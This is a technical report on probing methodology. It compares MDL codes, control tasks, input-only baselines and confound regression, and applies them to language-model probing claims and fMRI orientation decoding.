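*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes one way to measure how easily a probe can extract a feature from a network's activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, she can send a short message. The length of the message reflects both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to get a probe that good.

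In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

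where the sum runs over all later labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one.

Suppose 1,000 labels of four kinds are sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.5, the second block takes 300 bits. If the probability rises to 0.8, the third takes about 193, for a total of 693. On a harder task, the probe might still do no better than chance after the first block but reach 0.8 after the second. The second block would then take 600 bits, and the total would be 993 because this probe needed more examples to become as good as the first.

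Their other method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe itself. Alice sends a description of the probe's weights, followed by the labels compressed with that probe:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average of Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as β moves away from α, so a probe that needs many precise weights takes a longer code to transmit.

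Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, with a two-layer MLP. The table gives accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code: real | Code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

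On the word-level layer, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, presumably because a word's real tag can depend on context, while its random tag is always the same. The code for the random tags was still much longer, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Across ten probe settings on this layer, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight but never a shorter code.

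Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On another set of part-of-speech data, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

For the real tags, the first contextual layer has a shorter code than the second, which agrees with the later result from Hewitt and colleagues. For the random tags, the second layer's code is much longer than the first's, so subtracting the real-tag code length from the random-tag code length would favour the second layer, as selectivity did. How well a layer supports the real task is a different question from how badly it supports memorisation.

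Researchers who measure code length still have to make choices. Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing* that the result depends on the distribution α, which a researcher could choose to favour one kind of probe. Hewitt and colleagues note that the researcher must also pick a family of probes. But the code lengths that Voita and Titov measured were stable across the settings they tried. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

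### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks remain a common check, though researchers now study much larger models than ELMo. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports control tasks for five word-level tasks on BERT and a version of the Llama language model. In every case, accuracy was much lower on the random labels than on the real ones.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity during the training of two Pythia language models. The control scores hardly changed, so for many tasks the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the accuracy curve. For the length and depth of dependency edges, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative. These properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, while the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to decode from the activations. Negative selectivity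 therefore does not show that a model lacks the property.

Many recent papers cite Hewitt and Liang but use control labels that no probe could learn. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, shuffles the real labels to make its control task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole series of labels from one input sequence to another. On a task with two equally common answers, its control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. When control accuracy is at chance, "selectivity", which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, is the same as accuracy above chance and does not measure the probe's ability to memorise.

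A control task needs items that recur across training and test data, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's sentences, so giving each item a fixed random label is not enough. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test one fixed random answer and scores the probe by cross-validation. If no question appears in both training and test data, the probe cannot learn the random answers it is tested on, however flexible it is. The need for recurring items is also why Belinkov finds it unclear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences.

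*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count the letters in words, gives a good reason to omit the control task. Its training and test sets share no words, so memorising the training words would not help a probe on the test set. This split removes the memorisation shortcut instead of measuring it, but a probe could still use other patterns that words share, such as typical endings.

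Control tasks can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate a model's successful hidden states from its failed ones at different positions in a chain of reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

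Each of these controls targets a shortcut that the researchers had already identified. Barez and colleagues nevertheless describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For that to be true, high selectivity would also have to rule out shortcuts unrelated to memorising words.

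## Whether selectivity would have caught the orientation confounds

Selectivity would not have caught the orientation confounds. A control task changes the labels but not the stimuli or the recorded activity, so it can show how easily a probe learns arbitrary labels, but not why the recordings differed. The orientation decoders were plain linear classifiers, and the confound was in the stimuli. The algebra and the orientation examples below are original to this report.

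### A layer that contains only the confound

Suppose that a researcher probes a layer for part of speech. Let y be +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, let c be +1 for long words and −1 for short ones, and let the layer's activation be

h = βc + noise

Nouns and verbs of the same length produce the same activation on average, so the layer does not encode part of speech. But if most nouns in the data are long and most verbs are short, a probe can predict part of speech from length. If length (c) correctly predicts part of speech (y) for a share q of the words, and the noise is small, the probe's accuracy on the real task is q.

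Say there are 500 nouns and 500 verbs, all equally frequent in the training and test sentences, and q is 0.9 for both. The probe gets 90% right. In the control task, every word has its own random label, and the probe still has only length to go on. The best it can do is give all 500 long words whichever label happens to be more common among them, and likewise for the short words. In a group of n words, the more common label covers an average share of about

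½ + 1/√(2πn)

which is 51.8% for 500 words. Selectivity is therefore about 38 points. A layer that really encoded part of speech, with enough noise to limit the probe to 90%, would have almost the same selectivity.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) similarly argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even if a concept were completely erased from a representation, a probe could still predict it from a correlated property, about as often as the two labels agree. They also prove that a probe that chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes may use the correlated property even when the concept alone would suffice. Suppose the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number is the concept and the second is the confound, and the negative examples are their mirror images at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The concept alone separates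 the classes perfectly, with a margin of 1 on each side. Giving the concept and the confound equal weight widens the margin to 1.41, so the classifier uses both.

An experiment on an image network shows how accurate a probe can be when it relies on correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each kind, they collected pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe never saw the object in training, but it averaged 74% on held-out pictures, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. A control task that gave each picture a random label would score about 50%, because the labels learned in training would not help with new pictures. The second probe would therefore have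 a selectivity of about 24 points, compared with 31 for the ordinary probe.

The 74% is probably an overestimate of the role of context alone. The first probe was trained on pictures of horses and then used to select the pictures for the second, so those pictures may well have contained animals that share real features with horses.

An uneven mix of answers can also raise selectivity. *Cosine Misleads* reports a selectivity above 25 points for probes that predict the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. The control labels were equally likely to be A, B, C or D, but the real answer was A for 71 questions and D for 23. A probe that always answers "A" would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control labels, giving it about 12 points of selectivity without using the activations. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing control labels with the same frequencies as the real labels.

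### Eight orientations on a ring

Take two V1 voxels with a radial preference, one for the area directly to the right of the centre of gaze and one for the area up and to the right. They prefer 0 and 45 degrees. If their responses follow the cosine formula used earlier for spirals, their responses to a grating of orientation θ are

m + A cos 2θ and m + A sin 2θ

If these responses are plotted against each other, they go once around a circle as the grating makes a half turn. The eight orientations that Kamitani and Tong used, 22.5 degrees apart, are evenly spaced around it. The circle is the same whether the preference comes from tuned neurons or from stimulus vignetting, which produces the preference in Roth and colleagues' simulated voxels.

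Suppose the real task is to divide eight orientations into two classes, with the four from 0 to 67.5 degrees in one and the other four in the second. Each class is a block of neighbours on the ring, so a straight line can separate them with an accuracy of 1. The control task gives each orientation a fixed random label, with four orientations in each class, which can be done in 70 ways. A straight line crosses the ring at only two places, so it can separate only one block of neighbours from the rest. The table gives the best accuracy a line can reach for each arrangement, ignoring noise.

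| Labels around the ring | Number of labelings | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One block of each label | 8 | 8/8 |
| Two blocks of each, at least one block a single orientation | 32 | 7/8 |
| Two blocks of each, all two orientations long | 4 | 6/8 |
| Three blocks of each | 24 | 6/8 |
| Alternating labels | 2 | 5/8 |

The mean is

(8 × 8 + 32 × 7 + 28 × 6 + 2 × 5) / (70 × 8) = 0.83

Selectivity is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, whether tuned neurons or vignetting made the ring.

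Selectivity can even be higher for a pure edge effect than for a signal that includes columns. Pratte and colleagues found that most V1 voxels respond to orientation with more than one peak, which uneven samples of columns could easily produce. If the example also includes two voxels whose responses follow cos 4θ and sin 4θ, the decoder's weighted sum can change sign four times around the ring, so it can separate two blocks of each label. Its accuracy is 8/8 on 44 of the 70 labelings, 7/8 on 24 and 6/8 on two. The mean rises to 0.95 and selectivity falls to 0.05, because the added voxels carry more information about orientation, which makes random labels easier to learn. A researcher who treated selectivity as a measure of encoding would therefore rank the artefact higher.

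### One label for each orientation

Kamitani and Tong's decoder had eight possible answers, one for each orientation. A control task could shuffle these labels, so that every 45-degree grating is labeled "112.5", for example. The decoder would still learn the same eight patterns and confuse the same ones, so its accuracy would not change and selectivity would be zero. This would happen whether the signal comes from V1 neurons tuned to orientation or entirely from the edge of the stimulus. The same recordings thus give a selectivity of 0.17 with two classes and zero with eight.

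Two variations change the selectivity score. Hewitt and Liang draw each label independently, so several orientations could share a label, and a linear decoder might then do worse on the control task. Kamitani and Tong also scored errors in degrees, and shuffling the labels makes a confusion between neighbouring orientations a larger error on average. In both cases, the result depends only on where the eight patterns lie relative to each other and on the noise around them. If vignetting and tuned neurons produce the same patterns, no score calculated from the patterns and their labels can distinguish the two. Permutation tests and description length have the same limitation.

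### What selectivity does detect

Selectivity is informative when the data contain many types of item, the same types appear in both training and testing, and the probe is flexible enough to memorise them, as Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probes were.

More recently, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested probes on six language models with a task about the colours of objects, counting an answer as right if it was among the probe's ten best guesses. The flexible probes scored at least 82% on every model, but they did as well or better on the control labels. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score highly by listing the common ones whatever the input. The control prevented six false claims, although a baseline that always guessed the most common colours should have prevented them too.

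The control score also has to be meaningful in itself. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity on tasks about word sequences is higher than the real probe's score because the control score is negative. The paper uses R², which falls below zero when predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and the control probe had to predict labels for words it had not seen. Subtracting a negative control score raises selectivity but adds no information about the layer.

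Hewitt and Liang wrote that a good probe should be selective, and recommended selectivity for building intuition about how expressive a probe is, but they did not claim that it rules out confounds. Their multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in the singular name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suggested that the multilayer probe, being more flexible, was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name. If so, a more selective probe may avoid some misleading combinations of features, but a linear probe can still use any single feature that predicts the label.

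Ivanova and colleagues, with Hewitt as a co-author, treat the two problems separately. They cite the control-task experiments to show that an overly expressive probe can memorise random labels, and other work to show that artefacts in the data can explain a decoder's success. Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates genuine encoding, which treats a requirement for a good probe as evidence about the layer. *Cosine Misleads* concludes more narrowly that its result is not an artefact of the type of probe. A control task can support that kind of claim, but the paper's control labels were unlearnable, so they could not test it.

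### Building the control from the suspected confound

A natural fix is to build into the control task the confound that might explain the real score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this for position in a chain of reasoning. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, where guessing scores 0.5. On a Llama model, the real probes averaged 0.836. A control that gave each position a random label averaged 0.615, so the probes could partly read position from the activations. A control that shuffled the real labels within each position averaged 0.552. Position alone therefore explains little of the real score on average, but its contribution varies. For one set of multistep arithmetic problems, the reported figures imply a score of about 0.70 with shuffled labels, compared with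 0.88 with the real ones.

Shuffling within positions controls only for position. It mixes easy and hard questions, so a probe that detected easy questions would still beat the control.

A confound can raise a probe's score only if it predicts the label and the probe can decode it from the activity. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests both conditions for sex and recruitment site, by predicting each confound from the brain scans and the drinking label from each confound. It repeats these tests after each attempt to correct for the confounds.

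That study follows the procedure in *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017), which recommends running the exact decoding analysis on the experiment's design variables, on other measurements such as reaction times, and on simulated data. Its first example has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the signal is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second trial, whatever the condition. The averages for A and B are both 15, so an ordinary t-test finds no difference, but a decoder trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong.

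Suppose the left-out run is one in which A came first. In the remaining three runs, A has the values 10, 20 and 20, and B has 20, 10 and 10. The decoder learns that higher values mean A, so it misclassifies both conditions in the left-out run, where A is 10 and B is 20. Running the same decoder on the trial numbers also gives 0%, which reveals the problem, whereas a t-test on reaction times with the same pattern would not. Leaving out one run of each order at a time restores the score to 50%.

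For orientation, this kind of control would have given a selectivity of zero. If the researcher groups gratings by the pattern of their edges and shuffles labels within each group, every label stays the same, because in a single aperture every orientation has its own pattern. The control score therefore equals the real score. That is better than the misleading 0.17, because it shows that the experiment can't separate orientation from edges, but it doesn't show which one the decoder used. Simulating the confound, as Carlson did in 2014, would have been more useful. But Kamitani and Tong did test their decoder on the pixels of their gratings, and that did not reveal the problem. A check of this kind depends on representing the confound in the right form, and in 2005 few people were thinking about how an aperture changes an image's frequencies.

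A control built from a confound can also be too noisy to use. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) probes language models for signs that they saw a set of test questions during training. The probe compares suspect questions with reference questions that the model should not have seen, and it can use any difference between the two sets. To estimate the effect of surface differences, Braun split the reference questions into two groups that differed in a similar way, ran the same probe on them and subtracted the result. In four checks on models with known exposure, this correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation scores used to judge significance. Once Braun included that variation, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

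### What carries over from brains to networks

Much of the orientation dispute was about the effects of pooling hundreds of thousands of neurons in one voxel. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* warns that sophisticated analyses can mislead when researchers can't separate neural causes from effects of the measurement. This problem is much smaller in an artificial network, because it has no columns too small to resolve and no blood flow that blurs the signal.

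Researchers can reintroduce some of the problem by averaging activations over the tokens of a text. Görgen and colleagues describe a scanning experiment with 12 left button presses and 3 right presses per run, in which they averaged the signal for each side. The decoder appeared to find information about the button across much of the brain, even in the first two seconds after the press, before the blood response could have carried it. The average of 12 presses was less noisy than the average of 3, and a linear decoder can use that difference.

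The same thing can happen with texts of 12 and 3 tokens. Suppose each token contributes only independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The averages then have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.29 for the long texts and 0.58 for the short ones. A probe that answers "long" whenever the average is below 0.39 is right for 91% of the long texts and 25% of the short ones, or 58% overall. Shuffling the labels of the texts would reduce its accuracy to 50%, so it would appear to have 8 points of selectivity. Probing individual tokens avoids this effect.

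Better recording does not remove a confound in the stimuli. Edges produced apparent orientation tuning in mice even when researchers measured individual neurons. Probes trained on text can have the same problem. Braun discusses a probe that Liu and colleagues built to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Its AUROC was 0.698 on a test where the training texts were older than the others, so the two groups also differed in topic and style. It was only 0.540 and 0.519 on sets drawn from the same source. The models differed too, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what we would expect if the probe relied mostly on the date of the text. A control with random labels would not have revealed this, so Braun also asks for a comparison with the best classifier that a researcher can build from the surface differences alone.

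## Baselines computed from the input alone

Selectivity misses confounds in the input because it doesn't measure how well the label can be predicted from the input. Researchers can measure this directly by training a classifier on only a simple description of the input, such as the words in a sentence or the letters in a name. They then check how much more accurately a probe predicts the label from the network's activations.

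### Giving both probes the baseline

Hewitt and colleagues point out that training one probe on the baseline and another on the activations, then subtracting the scores, fails when the two contain different parts of the answer. Suppose word identity gives the right part of speech for 90 of 100 words, and a layer contains only the information needed to tag the other ten. A probe on the layer tags those ten correctly and has to guess the rest. If it guesses "noun" for all 90 and is right for 36, it scores 46. The difference is 46 − 90 = −44, even though the layer supplies the information that word identity lacks.

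Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

gain = score(B, H) − score(B, 0)

B is the baseline, H is the layer's activations, and 0 is a row of zeros that replaces the activations. In the example, the gain is 100 − 90 = 10.

Conditional probing can change conclusions about where a network holds information. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve contextual layers above its word-level layer, part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later layers when measured with separate probes. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word-level vector fades, while the information that context adds lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods give the same trends.

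Conditional probing also detects the confound that selectivity missed in the earlier example, where the layer contains only word length. With length as the baseline, the probe scores 90% with or without the layer, so the gain is zero. This works only if the baseline includes length or something from which length can be inferred.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg adds an upper reference point. Let T be the target, O a restricted description of the input, and I the full input. The floor is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O:

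floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling is the same quantity with I in place of O, and the headroom is the gap between them. If a probe on the activations H has a score of R²_H, its normalised score is

(R²_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe can score below the floor. We call it a floor because a score must exceed it to be evidence of anything beyond O.

The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 simulated studies of one effect. The network received each study's estimate and sampling variance, but it had to infer from the scatter of the estimates how much the true effects differed between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both the sampling variances and the variation in true effects. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the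 estimates.

On noisier studies than those in training, the largest network's probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a worse representation. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score hardly changed:

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, because the new data contained less information about the target. Without a ceiling, we might have blamed the network for that drop. The network did get worse at its actual task, though, as its error rose from 3% above that of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variation to about twice that estimator's error. A stable normalised score therefore doesn't show how well the network uses the information.

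### Spelling as a baseline for places and dates

Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about language models. For each floor, Garg trained standard classifiers on a surface description of the input, using the same training examples as the probe. For three of the claims, the description consisted of counts of n-grams (short strings of letters or words).

These floors measure what an ordinary classifier can learn from the text with the probe's own training data, and anything above that comes from what the network has learned or computes. They do not measure all the information in the text, which by the data-processing inequality is at least as much as any layer contains. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these three claims and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive normalised score.

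In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the Llama-2 models represent space and time. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of a name to predict a place's coordinates or the date of a person, work or headline. Garg's baseline predicted the same targets from the counts of every string of two to four characters in the name. The table compares its R² with the published values for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models.

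| Names | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

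For world places and the larger model, the calculation is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77.

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, presumably because names from the same country or language share letter patterns. Some of the US names also include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still did much better than spelling for the world and the United States, but not for New York City, where names often contain boroughs and numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but the largest model might just make better use of the cues in the names.

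The result for world places is good evidence that spelling doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy, but weaker evidence that the network encodes a map. A layer that identified only the country of each place would probably beat the spelling baseline too, since the probe could learn each country's average coordinates from its training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark worried about this kind of shortcut and tested probes on regions left out of training. For New York, the probes did only slightly better than chance on the held-out boroughs.

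### A board without flips

In the board game Othello, placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the player's color. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Probes on its activations could predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and the researchers took this as evidence that the network had formed a model of the board.

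Garg ran the released network on 1,000 random games and compared the probes with three descriptions of the moves. Each description adds to the one before, and none involves computing any flips. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. The first column of scores shows accuracy, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.46 on that measure.

| Description of the moves | Floor | Headroom recovered by nonlinear probe (accuracy 0.89) | Headroom recovered by linear probe (accuracy 0.74) |
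|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 72% | 33% |
| Also where and by whom the latest discs were placed | 0.66 | 68% | 24% |
| Also who played on the square, if anyone, and when | 0.80 | 45% | −30% |

The last description is the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A nonlinear classifier predicts the real board from this description with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear classifier, which is a fairer comparison with the linear probe, scores 0.76. Both are above the probe's 0.74, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. Conditional probing supports the same conclusion, since adding the activations to the description lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001.

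Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a linear probe does far better if its labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. In Garg's tests this probe was 99% accurate, against a floor of 81%, and recovered 92% of the headroom, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't track the board.

The choice of labels can matter a great deal, because a linear probe for disc colour can fail on a layer that has the whole board. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. A layer that contains both m and t therefore determines the colour of every disc, but a linear probe can only add its inputs, not multiply them.

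Comparing the first probe with the input-only baseline led to the correct conclusion about what that probe had shown. But a score below the baseline is evidence only about that kind of probe with those labels, and the layer may contain the feature in another form.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear direction in language models' activations separates true statements from false ones. In most of their data sets, wording alone predicts truth poorly. For example, Garg's classifiers, which used n-grams, scored 46% on statements about cities, where guessing gives 50%.

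The exceptions are statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where the baselines are 0.99 and 0.97. A linear classifier can presumably give each number word a weight that depends on its place in the sentence, and the sum of the weights shows which number is larger. High probe accuracy on these statements is almost no evidence that the network encodes more than the words and their positions.

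When the same classifier was trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, it got 0% right, because every pattern that had marked a true statement now marked a false one. The published probes also did badly on this test, scoring 7% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned the order of the numbers rather than whether the statement was true.

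Probes trained on both kinds of comparison did much better on an unrelated subject. On statements about Spanish words and their English translations, the published probes were 97% accurate with both models, while the wording classifier fell to chance (49%). The probes scored 96% and 99% when trained on statements about cities, half of them negated, and tested on negated statements about translations. The wording classifier scored 50% on the same test.

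Wording can't explain these results. The probes might still detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as the probability the model assigns to a statement, which an n-gram classifier can't measure.

### Who the user is

Chen and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a Llama-2 chat model represents its user internally. Their linear probes decoded age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A second set of probes, which they used to steer the model's answers, reached 91% to 96%.

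Garg's classifier, which saw only the words of the conversation, was 92% to 98% accurate. The accuracies of all four published reading probes fell within its margin of error. The researchers had generated the conversations by asking language models to play users with a given attribute, and these simulated users wrote in ways that revealed it. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's turns. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text.

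Normalised scores are nearly useless here. The floor for education is 0.97, which leaves only 0.03 of headroom, so a probe that scores 0.01 below the floor gets a normalised score of around −0.3. Garg compares the raw scores instead, and concludes that they can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' attributes. This seems right, because a model that had inferred a user's age would produce the same scores as one whose activations only preserved the user's words.

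### Random labels and surface differences together

Braun requires two controls for probes that look for signs of memorised test questions. The first uses random labels to detect faults in the procedure, such as test data leaking into training. The second is a classifier trained on surface differences between the suspect and reference texts. Braun's uses the average of word-level vectors, counts of short character strings, simple measures such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that a separate language model assigns to the text.

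The second control had no information about what the tested model had memorised, yet it was 86% accurate on WikiMIA, the test set of older and newer texts on which Liu and colleagues' probe had done best. On training and held-out text from the Pile, a large public collection, it scored between 49% and 52%. Braun therefore draws no conclusion about memorisation from WikiMIA, whatever the probe's score.

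Braun found that subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's doesn't work as a test for memorisation. In simulations where the model had memorised nothing, the difference falsely indicated memorisation 3% of the time when the control used 96 features, and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. Adding features weakened the control because it had to fit many more weights from the same number of examples. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% while the probe's did not fall, so the gap between them looked like memorisation.

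Braun's solution is to compare layers with each other, using weights that add up to zero. If a probe scores 70% on an early layer and 75% on a late one, the difference is 5 points whatever baseline the researcher subtracts from both. But surface differences can be easier to decode from some layers than others. In two models tested on WikiMIA, the accuracy due to surface differences varied by 13 and 29 points across layers. Braun has to estimate this variation and subtract it, and this is the correction that proved too noisy to support the study's one significant result.

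### Regressing a confound out of brain scans

Brain researchers more often remove a confound from the recordings than compare the decoder with a baseline. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested the usual methods by decoding whether a scan of brain structure came from a man or a woman. Men's brains are larger on average, so a decoder could succeed by using size alone. In 217 people, brain size alone scored 0.78 or 0.81, depending on the type of tissue measured. This score is what Garg calls the floor, and guessing would score 0.5.

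Confound regression fits a straight line that predicts each voxel's value x from the confound c, and keeps only what the line does not explain:

corrected x = x − (a + bc)

Here a and b are the fitted intercept and slope. Freeman and colleagues removed the radial map from V1 in much the same way. When Snoek and colleagues fitted the line to all 217 people and then trained the decoder, many of its scores fell significantly below chance. In simulated data with 1,000 features, a confound that matched the label perfectly and no signal, the decoder got every case wrong.

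In the extreme case, the confound matches the label perfectly. Suppose we leave out one person at a time for testing, but fit the confound regression to everyone, including that person. The regression makes the women's average exactly zero, and the men's too. If the woman left out has a corrected value of 3, the other women must average slightly less than zero, so the decoder learns that women have low values and classifies her as a man. If her value is −3, the other women average slightly more than zero, and the decoder is wrong again.

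The remedy is to fit the line to the training data only and apply it to both sets. With this change, Snoek and colleagues got scores that were lower than the uncorrected ones but still above chance. For scans of brain activity at rest, *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also reports that this version gives a better estimate of how a decoder will do on new people. Results were mixed when the new people came from a different data set with a different pattern of confounds.

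Another option is to discard people until brain size no longer predicts the label. Snoek and colleagues had to drop 100 of the 217 to do this for grey matter, and the decoder's scores often went up when they should have gone down. The people they dropped tended to be hard for the decoder to classify. In a simulated example chosen to show the effect clearly, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the rest.

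Simply adding the confound to the decoder's inputs doesn't help, because it gives the decoder more information to use. *Confounds in neuroimaging* calls this counterproductive. Conditional probing also adds the baseline to the inputs, but it then subtracts the score that the baseline gets alone, so the confound's contribution cancels.

Another limit of confound regression is that a straight line removes only linear effects, so a flexible decoder may still detect the confound in the corrected data. Conditional probing partly avoids this problem because its baseline probe can be as flexible as the probe it is compared with. Both methods miss anything that their description of the confound leaves out.

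### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

Researchers have to choose the baseline, and a weak one makes the probe's accuracy look more impressive than it should. In the Othello tests, the nonlinear probe's share of the headroom fell from 72% to 45% as the baseline used better descriptions of the moves. Kamitani and Tong's test on the pixels of their gratings was also an input-only baseline, but it was too weak to reveal the effect of the edges. The constrained model that Roth and colleagues used in 2022 was a much better baseline.

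Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores and, if no choice is obvious, reporting several of increasing strength. Braun recommends publishing the list of features so that critics can add to it. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither can show that the list of features is complete.

A baseline can also be too strong. An Othello baseline that computed the flips would score 100%, so no probe could beat it, even though the network also had to compute the flips to track the board. Similarly, a baseline that fully described the edges of a grating in a single aperture would identify every orientation, so decoding from V1 could not improve on it, even if every voxel were strongly tuned.

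A gain of zero over the baseline doesn't show that a system fails to encode a feature. If the temperature in a house could be predicted exactly from the hall clock, a thermometer wouldn't improve the prediction, but it would still measure the temperature.

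## Testing probes where the confound no longer predicts the answer

A baseline can't separate a feature from a confound that accompanies it in every example, but a researcher can do so by training the probe on data where the two mostly agree, then testing it on new data where they are unrelated or opposed. Roth and colleagues did this for orientation by training a decoder on gratings seen through rings and testing it on gratings seen through wedges.

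### What each kind of probe should score

Take nouns and verbs again, with word length as the confound. In long nouns and short verbs, length suggests the right answer. In short nouns and long verbs, it suggests the wrong one. Suppose a probe's score for a word is

s = ay + bc + noise

where y is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, c is +1 for long words and −1 for short ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The probe answers "noun" when s is above zero. It is right with probability Φ(a + b) where length agrees with part of speech and Φ(a − b) where they conflict. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table compares five probes for which a + b is 1.5.

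| What the score tracks | a | b | Long nouns, short verbs | Short nouns, long verbs | All four groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1.5 | 0 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Mostly part of speech | 1 | 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Both equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| Mostly length | 0.5 | 1 | 93% | 31% | 62% |
| Length | 0 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 50% |

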